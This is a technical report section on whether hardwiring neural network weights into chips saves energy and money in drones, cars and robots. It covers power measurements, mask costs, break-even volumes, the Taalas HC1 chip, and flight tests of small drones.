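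Storing weights in fewer bits is an alternative to hardwiring for getting the same energy saving. The proposed chip reads compressed weights and needs 31% of the energy it would need with 8-bit weights. The loss in reliability depended on the task. In simulated trials, the robots' success rate held up on five of eight sets of tasks.

### A palm-sized drone

The Crazyflie is a 27-gram research drone about ten centimetres across. *An Open Source and Open Hardware Deep Learning-powered Visual Navigation Engine* (2019) gives 7.3 watts for its four rotors and 0.277 watts for its original electronics. An added board with a camera and a GAP8 chip draws 0.064 watts, or 0.8% of the total, when running a navigation network in its most efficient setting. Niculescu and colleagues, who use the same drone and chip at higher speed, report less than 1.6% for the same share.

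If a hardwired replacement for the board used no power, total power would fall from 7.64 to 7.58 watts. The drone would fly about three and a half seconds longer on a battery assumed to last seven minutes.

A real replacement would save less. The racing network runs on GAP9, a newer chip with 1.5 megabytes of main on-chip memory, so the chip has to read most of the network's 6 megabytes of weights from external memory for every picture. Based on the LPDDR5X figure, reading all the weights at 33 pictures a second would take 8.7 milliwatts, or 0.1% of the rotor power. The drone uses a different type of memory, so the true figure may differ, but it would have to be many times higher to affect flight time noticeably.

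On a small drone, the weight of the neural network hardware matters more than the power it draws. In the standard physical model of a hovering rotor, the power needed is proportional to weight^1.5. One extra gram on a 27-gram drone therefore raises rotor power by 5.6%, or 0.41 watts, which is more than six times what the neural network board draws. A hardwired chip could save weight by making a separate memory chip unnecessary, but a heavier chip or board could cancel that benefit.

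Sensors can also use more power than the processor. In *Fully On-board Low-Power Localization with Multizone Time-of-Flight Sensors on Nano-UAVs* (2022), each distance sensor drew 0.32 watts, five times as much as the 2019 board. In total, sensing and processing used 0.98 watts, about 7% of the drone's power. The processor ran a conventional position-finding algorithm rather than a neural network.

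The case for hardwiring is stronger on even smaller drones. Niculescu and colleagues describe a class about two centimetres across that weighs less than a gram. These drones have about 0.1 watts of power, of which onboard electronics usually get 5 to 15%, or 5 to 15 milliwatts. The GAP8 board would use several times this budget, and reading the racing network's weights, at 8.7 milliwatts, would use most or all of it.

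Some of this saving is available without fixing any weights. MIT's *Miniaturizing the Brain of a Drone* (2017) reports that the computers on ordinary small drones used 10 to 30 watts, while a fingertip-sized prototype needed one watt to lift off. The MIT team built an FPGA design that used less than two watts to estimate a drone's motion from recorded flights. It kept its data in two megabytes of on-chip memory and used no external memory. Its algorithm was not a neural network, but a neural network small enough to fit on the chip could also avoid external memory.

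### An electric car

Peltonen (2026), in *From Smarter to Hungrier*, measured the power use of driver-assistance equipment in a laboratory. The computer, lidar (a laser distance scanner) and cameras together drew 108 watts while recording data. The computer accounted for 35 watts and the lidar for 42. No neural network was running, so a car in use would need more power.

Peltonen compares this with a car that uses 15 to 20 kilowatt-hours per 100 kilometres and concludes that a 100-watt computer adds less than 1% to the car's energy use, and a 1,000-watt computer about 5%. Those shares fit motorway speeds. The computer draws power for as long as the car is being driven, so at city speeds it uses more energy per kilometre and its share is larger. The next table assumes that the car uses 16 kilowatt-hours per 100 kilometres at both 100 and 25 kilometres an hour, which means 16 kilowatts at the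 higher speed and 4 kilowatts at the lower.

| Power for automated driving | Share of total at 100 km/h | Share of total at 25 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 100 watts | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 watts | 3.0% | 11% |
| 1,000 watts | 5.9% | 20% |

*Simulation to Reality* (2025), a survey of automated vehicle research, cites a worst case of 16%, which a powerful system could reach in slow traffic.

*Data Centers on Wheels* (Sudhakar, Sze and Karaman, 2023) modelled the emissions from computers in a worldwide fleet of self-driving cars. According to MIT News' *Computers that power self-driving cars could be a huge driver*, a billion 840-watt computers, each running in a car for an hour a day, would cause about as many emissions as all the data centres of the time. They would use about 307 terawatt-hours a year. In most scenarios, each computer had to use less than 1.2 kilowatts to keep emissions below the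 data-centre level. The model left out the sensors and the manufacture of the cars.

Sudhakar suggested specialised hardware as one remedy, but noted that it would have to run new algorithms over a car's 10- to 20-year life. A hardwired chip could not do this, though a chip with loadable weights might be able to.

Actual fleets are still much smaller than the modelled one. InsideEVs' *Autonomous Driving Tech Is Power-Hungry. Can Modern EVs Really Handle It?* reports fewer than 7,000 robotaxis in the United States and China. If each used one kilowatt for 20 hours a day, they would consume about 51 gigawatt-hours a year, one six-thousandth of the modelled fleet's use.

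The power each car needs for automated driving has come down. An analyst told InsideEVs that early Cruise robotaxis needed 1.5 to 3 kilowatts, while Waymo's Jaguars need about one kilowatt. Rivian aims for 1.1 kilowatts, and a Lucid manager described 500 watts as an industry target. Karaman now considers one kilowatt a reasonable goal for the next three to five years.

Driver-assistance computers in private cars use less power, but their consumption may be rising. SemiAnalysis found a label on Tesla's fourth-generation computer that corresponds to 160 watts. EVwire estimates that the next one could use up to about 800 watts under heavy load, or about 250 with optimisation.

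Loss of range is a poor measure of how much power a car's computers use. In one extreme case, InsideEVs reports an official range of 168 miles for Motional's Hyundai robotaxi, compared with 303 for the consumer version, and attributes the difference to the sensors and computers. Under the assumptions in the table above, this equipment would have to draw 3.2 kilowatts at 25 kilometres an hour, or 13 kilowatts at 100, to account for the whole loss. Air resistance and the equipment's weight probably account for part of it.

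Reading weights accounts for only a small part of the kilowatt a robotaxi's computers use. The Jetson AGX Thor can read about 273 gigabytes a second from memory. At 5.5 picojoules per bit, reading continuously at that rate takes 12 watts, while the whole module uses up to 130 watts. Hardwiring the weights would therefore save at most about 12 watts per computer in memory reads, which is 0.07% of the power a car uses at motorway speed, or 0.3% in the city.

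Slow robots can gain more than cars from efficient computing. *Hardware Acceleration of Vision-Language-Action Models* cites a mobile robot whose graphics processor can draw more than twice as much power as its motors. A delivery robot that moves at walking pace may use power more like this robot than like a car.

### Masks and replacement models

The most detailed cost estimates for hardwired chips come from Liu and colleagues, whose design stores each weight in the route of a metal wire. They estimate that a full set of masks for a 5-nanometre chip costs about $30 million. Giving each of their 16 chips for a 120-billion-weight model its own full set would cost $480 million. Because the weights affect only the upper metal layers, the chips can share 60 of about 70 masks, which reduces the total to $64.6 million.

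The first version would cost $184 million, including $119.4 million for expenses other than masks: wafers, testing, packaging, licensed designs, tools and services. A re-spin that changes only the weights would cost $44.3 million, of which $36.9 million would go to masks. The first version of a smaller model would cost an estimated $69 million with 32 billion weights and $38 million with eight billion. These estimates are based on chip layouts.

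Liu and colleagues calculate that over three years their hardwired machine would cost $186 million without updates, or $275 million with two re-spins to update the chips, compared with $530 million for 10,000 graphics processors in a data centre. A single installation can therefore recover the design cost, whereas a carmaker needs a separate chip in every car and saves only a little with each one.

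Small networks can use older, cheaper manufacturing processes. The most advanced 5-nanometre masks use extreme ultraviolet light and cost five to eight times as much as ordinary ones, according to Liu and colleagues. A 130-nanometre chip doesn't need them. Pai estimates that 22 million three-valued weights would take up 285 square millimetres at 130 nanometres. This suggests about 80 square millimetres for a network as large as the drone racing one, if it still works with such coarse weights.

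The calculations below use assumed costs of $100,000 for the 130-nanometre masks, $400,000 for the extra design and testing, and $50,000 for each replacement model. The replacement cost is low because only one kind of vertical connection in Pai's layout depends on the weights. A manufacturer would need actual quotes before relying on these figures.

### The break-even calculation

The number of vehicles needed to recover the cost is:

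break-even number = (extra cost of the first version + number of replacement models × cost of each) ÷ saving per vehicle

The extra cost of a hardwired design depends on what the company would do otherwise. It is the whole cost of the design if the company would buy a finished chip, but only the amount above its usual design costs if it develops its own chips anyway, as Waymo and Rivian do.

Cutting power use by 12 watts in a private car that drives an hour a day for 15 years would save 66 kilowatt-hours, worth $13 at an assumed $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. The same cut in a robotaxi that drives 20 hours a day for five years would save 438 kilowatt-hours, or $88. The energy saved by a small drone is worth less than a cent over 100 hours of flight, so the saving assumed for the drone is instead $2 from leaving out a memory chip.

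| Example | First version | Replacement models | Saving per vehicle | Break-even number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, small network at 130 nm | $0.5 million (assumed) | None | $2 (assumed) | 250,000 |
| Drone, same network | $0.5 million (assumed) | Four at $0.05 million (assumed) | $2 (assumed) | 350,000 |
| Private car, eight-billion-weight model | $38 million | None | $13 | 2.9 million |
| Private car, same model | $38 million | Three at $9.1 million (assumed) | $13 | 5.0 million |
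| Robotaxi, same model | $38 million | None | $88 | 430,000 |
| Robotaxi, same model | $38 million | Three at $9.1 million (assumed) | $88 | 740,000 |

The $9.1 million figure assumes that a re-spin costs the same fraction of the first version's cost as it does for the 120-billion-weight model. InsideEVs reports a forecast of 700,000 to 3 million robotaxis by 2035. If there are only 700,000, one company would have to put the same model into more than half of them to recover the cost of the first version. Even all 700,000 would be too few to pay for three replacement models as well.

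For the 120-billion-weight model, a saving of $88 per robotaxi would break even at 2.1 million robotaxis, or 3.6 million with three re-spins. This only illustrates the scale of the costs, because the complete machine draws 6.9 kilowatts, more than the example car needs to drive at 25 kilometres an hour.

The price of the chip could reverse the result. In the design by Liu and colleagues, the hardwired arrays take about 76 square millimetres per billion weights at 5 nanometres. At that density, the GR00T action network would fill 63 square millimetres, while the proposed loadable-weight chip for it takes 19 square millimetres at 7 nanometres, plus external memory. An eight-billion-weight model would need about 610 square millimetres, not far below the largest chip a factory can print. If the larger chip costs more than the memory and energy it saves, hardwiring adds to the cost of each vehicle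 and the manufacturer loses money at any volume.

A re-spin also changes only chips that haven't been made yet. Each car already on the road would need a new chip and a workshop visit, which would reduce the saving per vehicle. At an assumed $300 per replacement, a single recall would cost more than three times what a robotaxi saves in electricity over five years.

A company that makes only 10,000 drones would have to save $50 on each to recover the assumed $500,000. A chip supplier could spread the cost by selling the same hardwired network to many drone makers, but those makers would all have to use cameras that suit the network and accept the same errors in its weights.

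## Measurements on manufactured chips

The break-even figures above come from estimates for hardwired chips that nobody has manufactured. Taalas's HC1, a working chip launched in February 2026 with a whole language model in its circuits, makes it possible to check some of them. Most of the chips measured on vision, sound and position tasks have loadable weights.

### Llama 3.1 8B on one chip

HC1 holds the eight billion weights of Llama 3.1 8B. According to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*, TSMC makes the chip on a 6-nanometre process. The chip has 53 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres, close to the largest area a factory can print. The weights are stored in read-only memory. Rewritable memory on the same chip holds the adapters and the cache of earlier tokens, so HC1 needs no external high-bandwidth memory.

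Taalas keeps the details of the circuit secret. Bajic, its chief executive, told The Next Platform that one transistor stores four bits and also does the multiplication, and that the method is fully digital. If each weight takes one transistor, the weights use only 15% of the chip's transistors. The rest must do the adding, hold the cache and control the calculation.

HC1 occupies 102 square millimetres per billion weights, including all those circuits. The design by Liu and colleagues needs 76 square millimetres on a slightly denser process, excluding the cache and the connections to other chips. The manufactured chip therefore suggests that their area estimate is realistic.

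Taalas reports about 17,000 tokens a second for a single user. The table compares that speed with other chips running the same model, using figures from heise online.

| Chip | Tokens per second for one user | Source of the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | About 17,000 | Taalas |
| Taalas HC1, public chatbot | Almost 16,000 | heise online |
| Cerebras | 1,936 | Artificial Analysis, an independent tester |
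| SambaNova | 916 | Artificial Analysis |
| Groq | 609 | Artificial Analysis |
| Nvidia H200 | About 230 | Nvidia |

The chatbot test supports the claimed speed but provides no evidence about power. At 17,000 tokens a second, a 100-token answer takes 6 milliseconds, during which a car at 30 metres a second travels 18 centimetres. At the H200's speed, the same answer takes 0.43 seconds and the car travels 13 metres.

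### Energy per token

Bajic puts the power of an HC1 card at about 200 watts. Dividing by the speed gives the energy per token:

200 joules per second ÷ 17,000 tokens per second = 0.012 joules per token, or 12 millijoules

A server with ten cards draws 2,500 watts, which raises the figure to 15 millijoules. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* gives about 250 watts per card, probably by dividing the server's power by ten. The server's power also covers two ordinary processors, so the two power figures are compatible.

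A loadable-weight chip with external LPDDR5X memory would need 132 millijoules just to read eight billion three-bit weights, at the 5.5 picojoules per bit used earlier. HC1 needs about a tenth of that energy for the entire calculation. This strongly supports hardwiring a language model that serves one user, although HC1's power figure comes from the company.

Taalas's comparison with Nvidia is less reliable. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) repeats the company's claim that HC1 is 73 times as fast as an H200 at one-tenth the power. Nvidia rates the H200 at up to 700 watts, so the 200-watt HC1 card draws more than a quarter as much, rather than a tenth. At 700 watts and 230 tokens a second, the H200 would use 3 joules per token, about 260 times as much as HC1. However, a data centre would normally run many conversations on an H200 at once and use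 each weight it reads for all of them, which greatly reduces the energy per token.

Two hundred watts is a lot of power for a drone. It is 26 times what the Crazyflie uses in total, including its neural network board, and at least six times what MIT reported for the computers on ordinary small drones. A car could supply 200 watts, but that would be 40% of the 500 watts that a Lucid manager described as the industry's target for automated driving.

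A vehicle might not need the chip's full speed. At 1,000 tokens a second and 12 millijoules per token, the chip would draw only 12 watts if its power fell in proportion to its workload. That is unlikely, because its 53 billion transistors leak current even when idle. To save power, a designer could switch off parts of the chip between answers or build a slower version that reuses more of its circuits.

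### What the small weights cost in quality

HC1 stores each weight in three or six bits. Bajic acknowledges that this makes the chip's answers worse than those of the same model on a graphics processor. The Kaitchup, whose author is a Taalas contractor working on evaluation and quantisation, states that the low precision "clearly impacts model quality" but that the problem should be easy to fix in later chips.

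Neither gives an accuracy score, so it is unclear how much quality HC1 loses for its speed and energy savings. Results from other models can't show this, because coarse weights degrade some models much more than others. Even an average score would not be enough for a vehicle, because a model could keep nearly all its general knowledge and still get worse at a rare task, such as working out which of two temporary road signs applies.

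Nobody can restore HC1's weights to eight bits if such an error appears later, so engineers would need to test the exact three-bit and six-bit model in software before ordering the masks.

### Plans for larger models

The next version, HC2, should hold up to 20 billion weights per chip and use standard four-bit numbers. In February 2026, Bajic planned to deploy it the following winter. The published results for larger models are simulations, including the 12,000 tokens a second that The Kaitchup gives for DeepSeek R1, a model with 671 billion weights. The Next Platform guesses that running DeepSeek R1 would take about 35 cards, which fits HC2's planned capacity. HC1 would need 84 chips to hold the same number of weights.

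Taalas's spending gives a rough check on the cost estimates too. The company, which had a team of 24, had spent $30 million by the time it launched HC1. Liu and colleagues estimate that the first version of an eight-billion-weight model would cost $38 million on a 5-nanometre process. The figures cover different expenses, but they suggest that the estimate is the right order of magnitude.

Replacement models could be cheaper than the break-even table assumes. Only two of HC1's more than 100 layers change with the model, according to SiliconANGLE, whereas the design by Liu and colleagues needs about ten new masks. A Taalas manager told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as having it made into chips in reasonable volumes. That may persuade a company that has spent a billion dollars on training to put its model into chips, but a drone maker whose network cost a few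 thousand dollars to train would still have to pay for masks.

AMD (2026) announced on 6 August that it had agreed to buy Taalas. *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026) reports that AMD completed the purchase on 17 November for about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on certain conditions. Webrazzi's *AMD, yapay zeka çipi girişimi Taalas'ı yaklaşık 2,9 milyar dolara satın aldı* (2026) gives the same total.

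AMD plans to use Taalas chips in data centres, combining them with its own graphics processors and server racks and programming them through its existing software, ROCm. A hardwired chip in such a system would still depend on a large software stack. According to heise online, Taalas was already targeting data centres before the purchase, not devices that run models locally, so it was not aiming at vehicles either.

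### Google's "frozen" chip

In July 2026, The Information's *Google Plans New ‘Frozen’ Chip to Run Its AI Models* reported that Google was developing a server chip around the design of its Gemini model. Employees expected the chip, informally called Frozen v2, to serve 6 to 10 times as many tokens per unit of energy as Google's newest Tensor Processing Units.

Despite its name, Frozen v2 would be a loadable-weight chip, because it would fix the architecture (the arrangement of layers and the operations between them) but not the weights. *Google Frozen chip* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Google has not confirmed the project and gives 2028 as the earliest date for its use. The chip's efficiency figures are projections for an unfinished design.

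James (2026), in *Google reportedly developing 'Frozen v2' chip with Gemini's architecture*, reports that an earlier version of Google's chip, closer to HC1, would have fixed Gemini's weights in the hardware. According to The Decoder's *Google's Frozen v2 chip reportedly bakes Gemini's architecture directly into silicon*, Google dropped this version because each chip would have run only one release of Gemini and gone out of date too quickly.

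If fixed weights go out of date too quickly even in Google's data centres, a carmaker should be cautious about hardwiring a network it expects to improve often. This concern is weaker for a small network whose task rarely changes, such as detecting a dirty camera lens.

### Vision

Designers of cars and drones can already choose from many chips with loadable weights. heise online reports that Infineon, STMicroelectronics, NXP, TI and Renesas all sell chips with built-in neural network processors, and that current processors of this kind perform 10 to 90 trillion 8-bit operations a second.

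For fixed weights, the closest measured evidence comes from compute-in-ROM macros, blocks of memory and arithmetic circuits that engineers manufacture and test separately from a complete chip. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Cramming More Weight Data Onto Compute-in-Memory Macros*, made one that stores 3,984 kilobits per square millimetre on a 65-nanometre process. At that density, MobileNetV2's 3.4 million weights would take up 6.8 square millimetres at eight bits each. The density of Zhang and colleagues' simulated design looks plausible, since it is about 25% higher on the same process.

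A macro's energy figures are harder to apply to a vehicle because a macro is only one part of a working camera chip. To find the energy per frame, engineers would have to measure the complete chip at the camera's frame rate.

Another way to save energy is to put the network into the image sensor. Sony's IMX500, announced in 2020, stacks a layer of pixels on a processor with its own memory. *A 1/2.3inch 12.3Mpixel with On-Chip 4.97TOPS/W CNN Processor* (Eki et al., 2021) describes a 65-nanometre pixel layer and a 22-nanometre processor layer. The network's weights can be loaded onto the chip. Sony reports that it runs MobileNetV1, the predecessor of MobileNetV2, in 3.1 milliseconds.

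Such a sensor can send a short list of objects instead of millions of pixel values, which saves energy on the connection to the main computer. In a car, however, other networks may need the same picture, and investigators may want it after a crash. If the sensor has to send the whole picture for these uses, it loses most of that saving.

*A 0.62mW Ultra-Low-Power Convolutional-Neural-Network Face-Recognition Processor* (Bong, Choi and colleagues, 2017) describes a 65-nanometre system with loadable weights. It drew 0.62 milliwatts while checking one face a second. A simple circuit in the image sensor detects light and dark patterns that resemble a face and starts the neural network only when it finds one. The system was 97% accurate on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of photographs.

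One picture a second is enough to unlock a phone, but a car at 30 metres a second would travel 30 metres between pictures. The two-stage method also poses a safety risk, because if the simple circuit misses a pedestrian, the network never processes the picture and can't correct the mistake. A chip like this might check whether a driver is present, but obstacle detection needs a network that runs on every picture.

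### Speech and other sound

Word-recognition chips use so little power that they can stay on all the time. *A 23-μW Keyword Spotting IC With Ring-Oscillator-Based Time-Domain Feature Extraction* (Kim, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes one built on a 65-nanometre process. Analogue circuits split the sound into 16 frequency bands, and a small neural network with loadable weights identifies the word. The chip draws 23 microwatts, responds within 12.4 milliseconds and classifies more than 86% of recordings correctly in a 12-category test. *A 510nW 0.41V Low-Memory Low-Computation Keyword-Spotting Chip* (Shan and colleagues, 2020) reports 0.51 microwatts for a 28-nanometre chip with one-bit weights.

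Hardwiring such a word detector would save a car at most 23 microwatts, or about 0.2 watt-hours a year, so there is little reason to do it to save energy. Hardwiring could still make the chip cheaper or smaller if a supplier sold the same detector in millions of products. Polyn, a company that builds trained networks from fixed analogue components, announced in October 2025 that it had manufactured and tested a chip that detects speech.

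A spoken "stop" that halts a delivery robot could be safety-critical, and an accuracy of 86% would be far too low for it. Siren detection is also safety-critical if a driverless car relies on it to give way to an ambulance. Waymo's robotaxis carry external microphones partly to detect sirens. Voice commands for music or navigation are not safety-critical, because the driver can repeat a command that the chip missed.

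Detecting a siren is harder than detecting a word spoken near the microphone, because the siren is distant and mixed with traffic and wind noise. The car also needs to know the siren's direction. In *Listening for Sirens*, Marchegiani and Newman (2018) tested software neural networks that remove background noise, classify the remaining sound and estimate its direction. The networks identified the type of alarm correctly in 94% of cases. The median error in direction was 7.5 degrees with half a second of sound and 2.5 degrees with two and a half seconds.

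Waiting for the more accurate direction estimate takes two extra seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 28 metres. A practical system could slow the car after the first estimate and choose where to pull over after the second. These results come from software, so they can't show how much power a siren-detection chip would need.

Accuracy on separate recordings is also a poor guide to the number of false alarms during a whole journey. A detector that makes one decision a second makes 3,600 an hour, so even if it mistook only 0.1% of ordinary traffic sounds for a siren, it would give three or four false alarms an hour. A manufacturer would therefore need long recordings of normal driving as well as recordings of sirens.

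### Position and spatial reasoning

Visual-inertial odometry lets a drone without satellite navigation estimate its position by tracking fixed points from one camera image to the next and combining their movement with acceleration and rotation measurements. MIT's FPGA design for this task, described earlier, used almost two watts. Its successor, Navion, was a custom 65-nanometre chip with an area of 20 square millimetres.

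*Navion* (Suleiman, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of a position-estimating chip on recordings from a small drone. The chip processed 20 pairs of pictures a second at an average of 2 milliwatts, or 0.1 millijoules per pair. At its highest speed, it processed 171 pairs a second at 24 milliwatts. The team achieved this efficiency by compressing the data to fit entirely in on-chip memory. The chip runs a conventional algorithm without a neural network, so its results can't be credited to fixed weights. Even without them, a position-estimating chip can use less than a thousandth of a palm-sized drone's power.

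Neural networks can help recognise the same place from different angles or in different light. *An 879GOPS 243mW 80fps VGA Fully Visual CNN-SLAM Processor* (2019), from the University of Michigan, describes a 28-nanometre chip that uses a neural network to find recognisable points in each picture. Other circuits match these points to estimate the camera's position and build a map. The chip processes 80 pictures a second at 243 milliwatts, or 3 millijoules per picture.

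That is 30 times as much as Navion uses for a pair of pictures, although the Michigan chip also does more work. The network that finds the points could be hardwired, because its task stays the same wherever the drone flies, but the map would have to stay in rewritable memory.

Some newer methods store the map in a neural network's weights. *Space-Mate* (2024), from the Korean university KAIST, presents a 28-nanometre chip that trains small networks to represent the shape and appearance of a room while the camera moves through it. The chip draws 303.5 milliwatts. The weights change with every new view, so a manufacturer could not fix them in advance.

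### Driving models that reason in language

Spatial reasoning in a car includes both estimating position and judging situations, such as whether a van with an open door is about to pull out. Some recent driving models describe such a situation in words before choosing a path. The table shows how much chip area three of these models would need at HC1's 102 square millimetres per billion weights.

| Model | Weights | Area at HC1's density |
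|---|---|---|
| *EMMA* (Waymo, 2024) | 1.8 billion | 183 mm² |
| *DriveVLM* (2024) | 9.6 billion | 978 mm² |
| *Alpamayo-R1* (Nvidia, 2025) | About 10 billion | 1,019 mm² |

*EMMA* would fit on a chip less than a quarter of HC1's size. The two larger models would each need two chips with HC1's capacity, but HC2 should be able to hold either. The number of weights is therefore no longer the main obstacle to hardwiring a driving model.

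Camera input is more of a problem. HC1 takes in text, while a driving model first has to turn several pictures into hundreds or thousands of image tokens. At the speed HC1 writes text, taking in 1,000 image tokens would take 59 milliseconds. It could probably process them faster, because all the image tokens are available at once, whereas each word of an answer depends on the words before it.

Hardwiring saves less energy on image tokens because a chip with loadable weights can fetch each weight once and use it for all 1,000 of them. Hardwiring would therefore help most with models that generate long reasoning about a few images.

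Ordinary processors may also be fast enough. Nvidia reports that *Alpamayo-R1* took 99 milliseconds per decision in road tests, during which a car moving at 30 metres a second travels about 3 metres. A hardwired version could use the saved time to reason for longer, but this would make the car safer only if it led to better decisions.

### Why peak operations per watt can mislead

Chip makers often advertise how many operations per second a chip can perform per watt, usually assuming that every arithmetic unit is always busy. In a vehicle, many units sit idle until weights, activations or the next picture arrive.

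The H200's advertised peak is about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second at 700 watts, or 2.8 trillion per watt. Llama 3.1 8B needs about 16 billion operations per token, counting each multiplication and each addition as one. At 230 tokens a second, the H200 performs 3.7 trillion useful operations a second, less than 0.2% of its peak. HC1 performs about 272 trillion useful operations a second at 200 watts, or 1.4 trillion per watt. The H200's advertised figure per watt is twice HC1's, but for a single user the H200 needs about 260 times as much energy per token.

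The same chip can perform very differently on two vision networks. Chen, Krishna and colleagues (2017) measured the chip described in *Eyeriss*, a 65-nanometre design with loadable weights and 168 multiply-accumulate units. They ran the image-processing layers of AlexNet and VGG-16, which both classify photographs.

| Network | Pictures per second | Power | Energy per picture | Share of peak speed |
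|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 35 | 278 milliwatts | 8 millijoules | 69% |
| VGG-16 | 0.7 | 236 milliwatts | 337 millijoules | 32% |

VGG-16 needs 23 times as many multiply-accumulates per picture as AlexNet but uses 42 times as much energy, so energy use per picture cannot be predicted from the chip's peak efficiency alone.

The AlexNet result also depends on processing four pictures at a time, which lets the chip reuse its weights. With a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, the first picture would wait 100 milliseconds for the other three. That delay is too long for a car that brakes for pedestrians, so the chip would have to process each picture as it arrives and would use more energy.

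Leakage current also rises as a chip heats up, and a chip behind a windscreen in summer may have to slow down to avoid overheating. A carmaker should therefore measure the energy and the longest delay per decision with the actual network, one picture at a time, at the highest temperature the car is designed for. The measurement should include the camera connection and external memory.

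## Flight experiments with neural networks on small drones

Since 2014, researchers have flown small drones that carry neural networks on low-power chips. Flights test conditions that bench measurements leave out, such as a tilting camera, an overloaded sensor or an obstacle unlike anything in the training images. The chips either had loadable weights or learned in flight, so the results are better evidence about small networks than about hardwired ones.

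An early example was a prototype chip from HRL Laboratories, an American research company. According to Defense One's *Tiny drone with brain-like chip learns on the fly* (2014), the chip had 576 silicon neurons and processed signals from optical, ultrasound and infrared sensors. As the drone flew through three rooms, the chip recognised whether each was new or familiar. MIT Technology Review, in an account reposted by DIY Drones, reported that the drone weighed 93 grams, including 18 for the chip, and that the chip used 50 milliwatts. By the hovering formula used earlier for the Crazyflie, carrying those 18 grams raises rotor power by about 38%, which takes far more energy than running the chip. The chip learned the rooms during the flight, which a hardwired chip could not do.

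### Avoiding obstacles with a palm-sized drone

PULP-Dronet is a neural network that steers a Crazyflie along a corridor or street. For each camera image, it outputs a probability of collision and a steering angle. *A 64mW DNN-based Visual Navigation Engine for Autonomous Nano-Drones* (2018) describes the first version, which ran on a five-gram board. *An Open Source and Open Hardware Deep Learning-powered Visual Navigation Engine* later released the design and reported up to 18 decisions a second.

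Niculescu and colleagues tested a second version in much more detail. The network is older than their 2026 paper, since *Distilling Tiny and Ultra-fast Deep Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation on Nano-UAVs* (2024) already presents a successor. The version they tested has about 320,000 eight-bit weights, which the GAP8 chip loads from memory. In its most efficient setting, the chip draws about 40 milliwatts and processed 8.7 pictures a second in flight. At full speed, it draws 119 milliwatts and processed 12.8 pictures a second.

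In one test, a cardboard sheet appeared 1.5 metres in front of the drone. The drone stopped in time from speeds of up to 1.41 metres a second with the chip in its efficient setting, and up to 1.65 with the chip running at full speed. The full-speed setting used three times as much power and raised the maximum safe speed by 17%.

The drone also flew along a 110-metre corridor, five times at each speed setting. It completed every flight at average speeds up to 1.72 metres a second, four of five at 1.96 and one of five at 2.29. At the highest speeds it tilted so far forward that its camera pointed mostly at the floor, a problem that a faster chip, hardwired or not, would not solve.

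The training data included pictures of this corridor, so Niculescu and colleagues also tested the drone in places that were not in that data. It flew at about half a metre a second. A flight counted as successful if the drone followed its path for at least a minute without crashing or, in the tunnel, if it reached the end.

| Place | No obstacle | Standing obstacle | Moving obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
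| Workplace corridor | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Office | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Narrow cardboard tunnel | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Public street | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

In the tunnel, the drone stopped near the standing obstacle, drifted slowly towards it and crashed. This happened because some training pictures had labels only for steering and others only for collisions, so the network learned to follow a lane and to detect obstacles, but not to steer around them. The steering pictures came from American roads, and in several tests of a left turn the drone kept to the right side of its path.

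Ordinary code can correct some of a network's weaknesses. With certain obstacles ahead, the collision probability jumped between more than 0.8 and less than 0.3. The team added code to the flight controller that keeps a running total of how far the probability has been above 0.3 and adds a fifth of that total to the current value. The code then sets the speed:

speed = target speed × (1 − collision probability)²

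With a target of 2 metres a second and a probability of 0.5, the drone slows to 0.5 metres a second. This correction would work equally well with a hardwired network. To add the missing steering skill, Niculescu and colleagues suggest either training the network on new data or adding a decision step between the network and the flight controller. Only the new training would change the network's weights.

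Later networks for the same chip are faster or smaller. *NanoCockpit* (2026) runs one with 331,000 weights up to 30 times a second. In its test, the drone flew towards an obstacle and had to stop between 0.15 and 2 metres from it. At 3 metres a second, it succeeded in three of five runs. It did better making 30 decisions a second than making five, but the two versions also started braking at different collision probabilities, so the faster rate may not explain the whole difference.

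*Distilling Tiny and Ultra-fast Deep Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation on Nano-UAVs* shrinks the second PULP-Dronet 168-fold, to about 1,900 weights if these are also eight-bit. Li's FPGA test needed about ten lookup tables per fixed weight, so a circuit that applied these weights to one position in the picture at a time would need roughly 20,000 lookup tables. A network of this size would be a practical first one to hardwire, although doing so would save almost no energy on a drone whose rotors use 7.3 watts.

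### Spiking networks and event cameras

An event camera saves energy because each pixel sends a signal only when its brightness changes, instead of repeating its value in every frame. A neuron in a spiking network adds up its inputs over time and sends a one-bit pulse, or spike, when the total passes a threshold. The receiving neuron just adds the connection's weight, without multiplying, and the chip can skip inputs that send no spike.

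Researchers at Delft University of Technology combined the two on a one-kilogram drone with Loihi, an experimental Intel chip for spiking networks with loadable weights. *Fully neuromorphic vision and control for autonomous drone flight* (Paredes-Vallés, Hagenaars and colleagues, 2023) describes a network of 28,800 neurons that runs 200 times a second and estimates the drone's motion from a camera pointed at the floor. A separate computer on the drone converts the spikes into commands for thrust and tilt, and PX4, a widely used flight-control program, turns these into motor speeds.

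The drone hovered, landed and flew sideways at 16 commanded speeds. It landed well but could not reach the highest sideways speed, partly because air resistance seemed higher than in the simulator. A hand-tuned conventional controller that used the same motion estimates reached that speed.

The Loihi chip reportedly used 27 microjoules per decision, about 3,200 times less than a Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer. This comparison counts only the power above idle, and the team measured it on a bench with a larger Loihi board and data already in memory. That board drew 0.938 watts when idle and 0.946 watts when running. Including idle power, each decision took about 3.5 millijoules on Loihi and 160 millijoules on the Jetson, or about 46 times less on Loihi.

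Paredes-Vallés and colleagues also point out that the Jetson is not designed to simulate spiking networks and could run an ordinary network more efficiently. The spiking network's error in estimating motion was also 50% larger than that of the best ordinary network. The measurements therefore can't show how much energy the spikes themselves save at equal accuracy.

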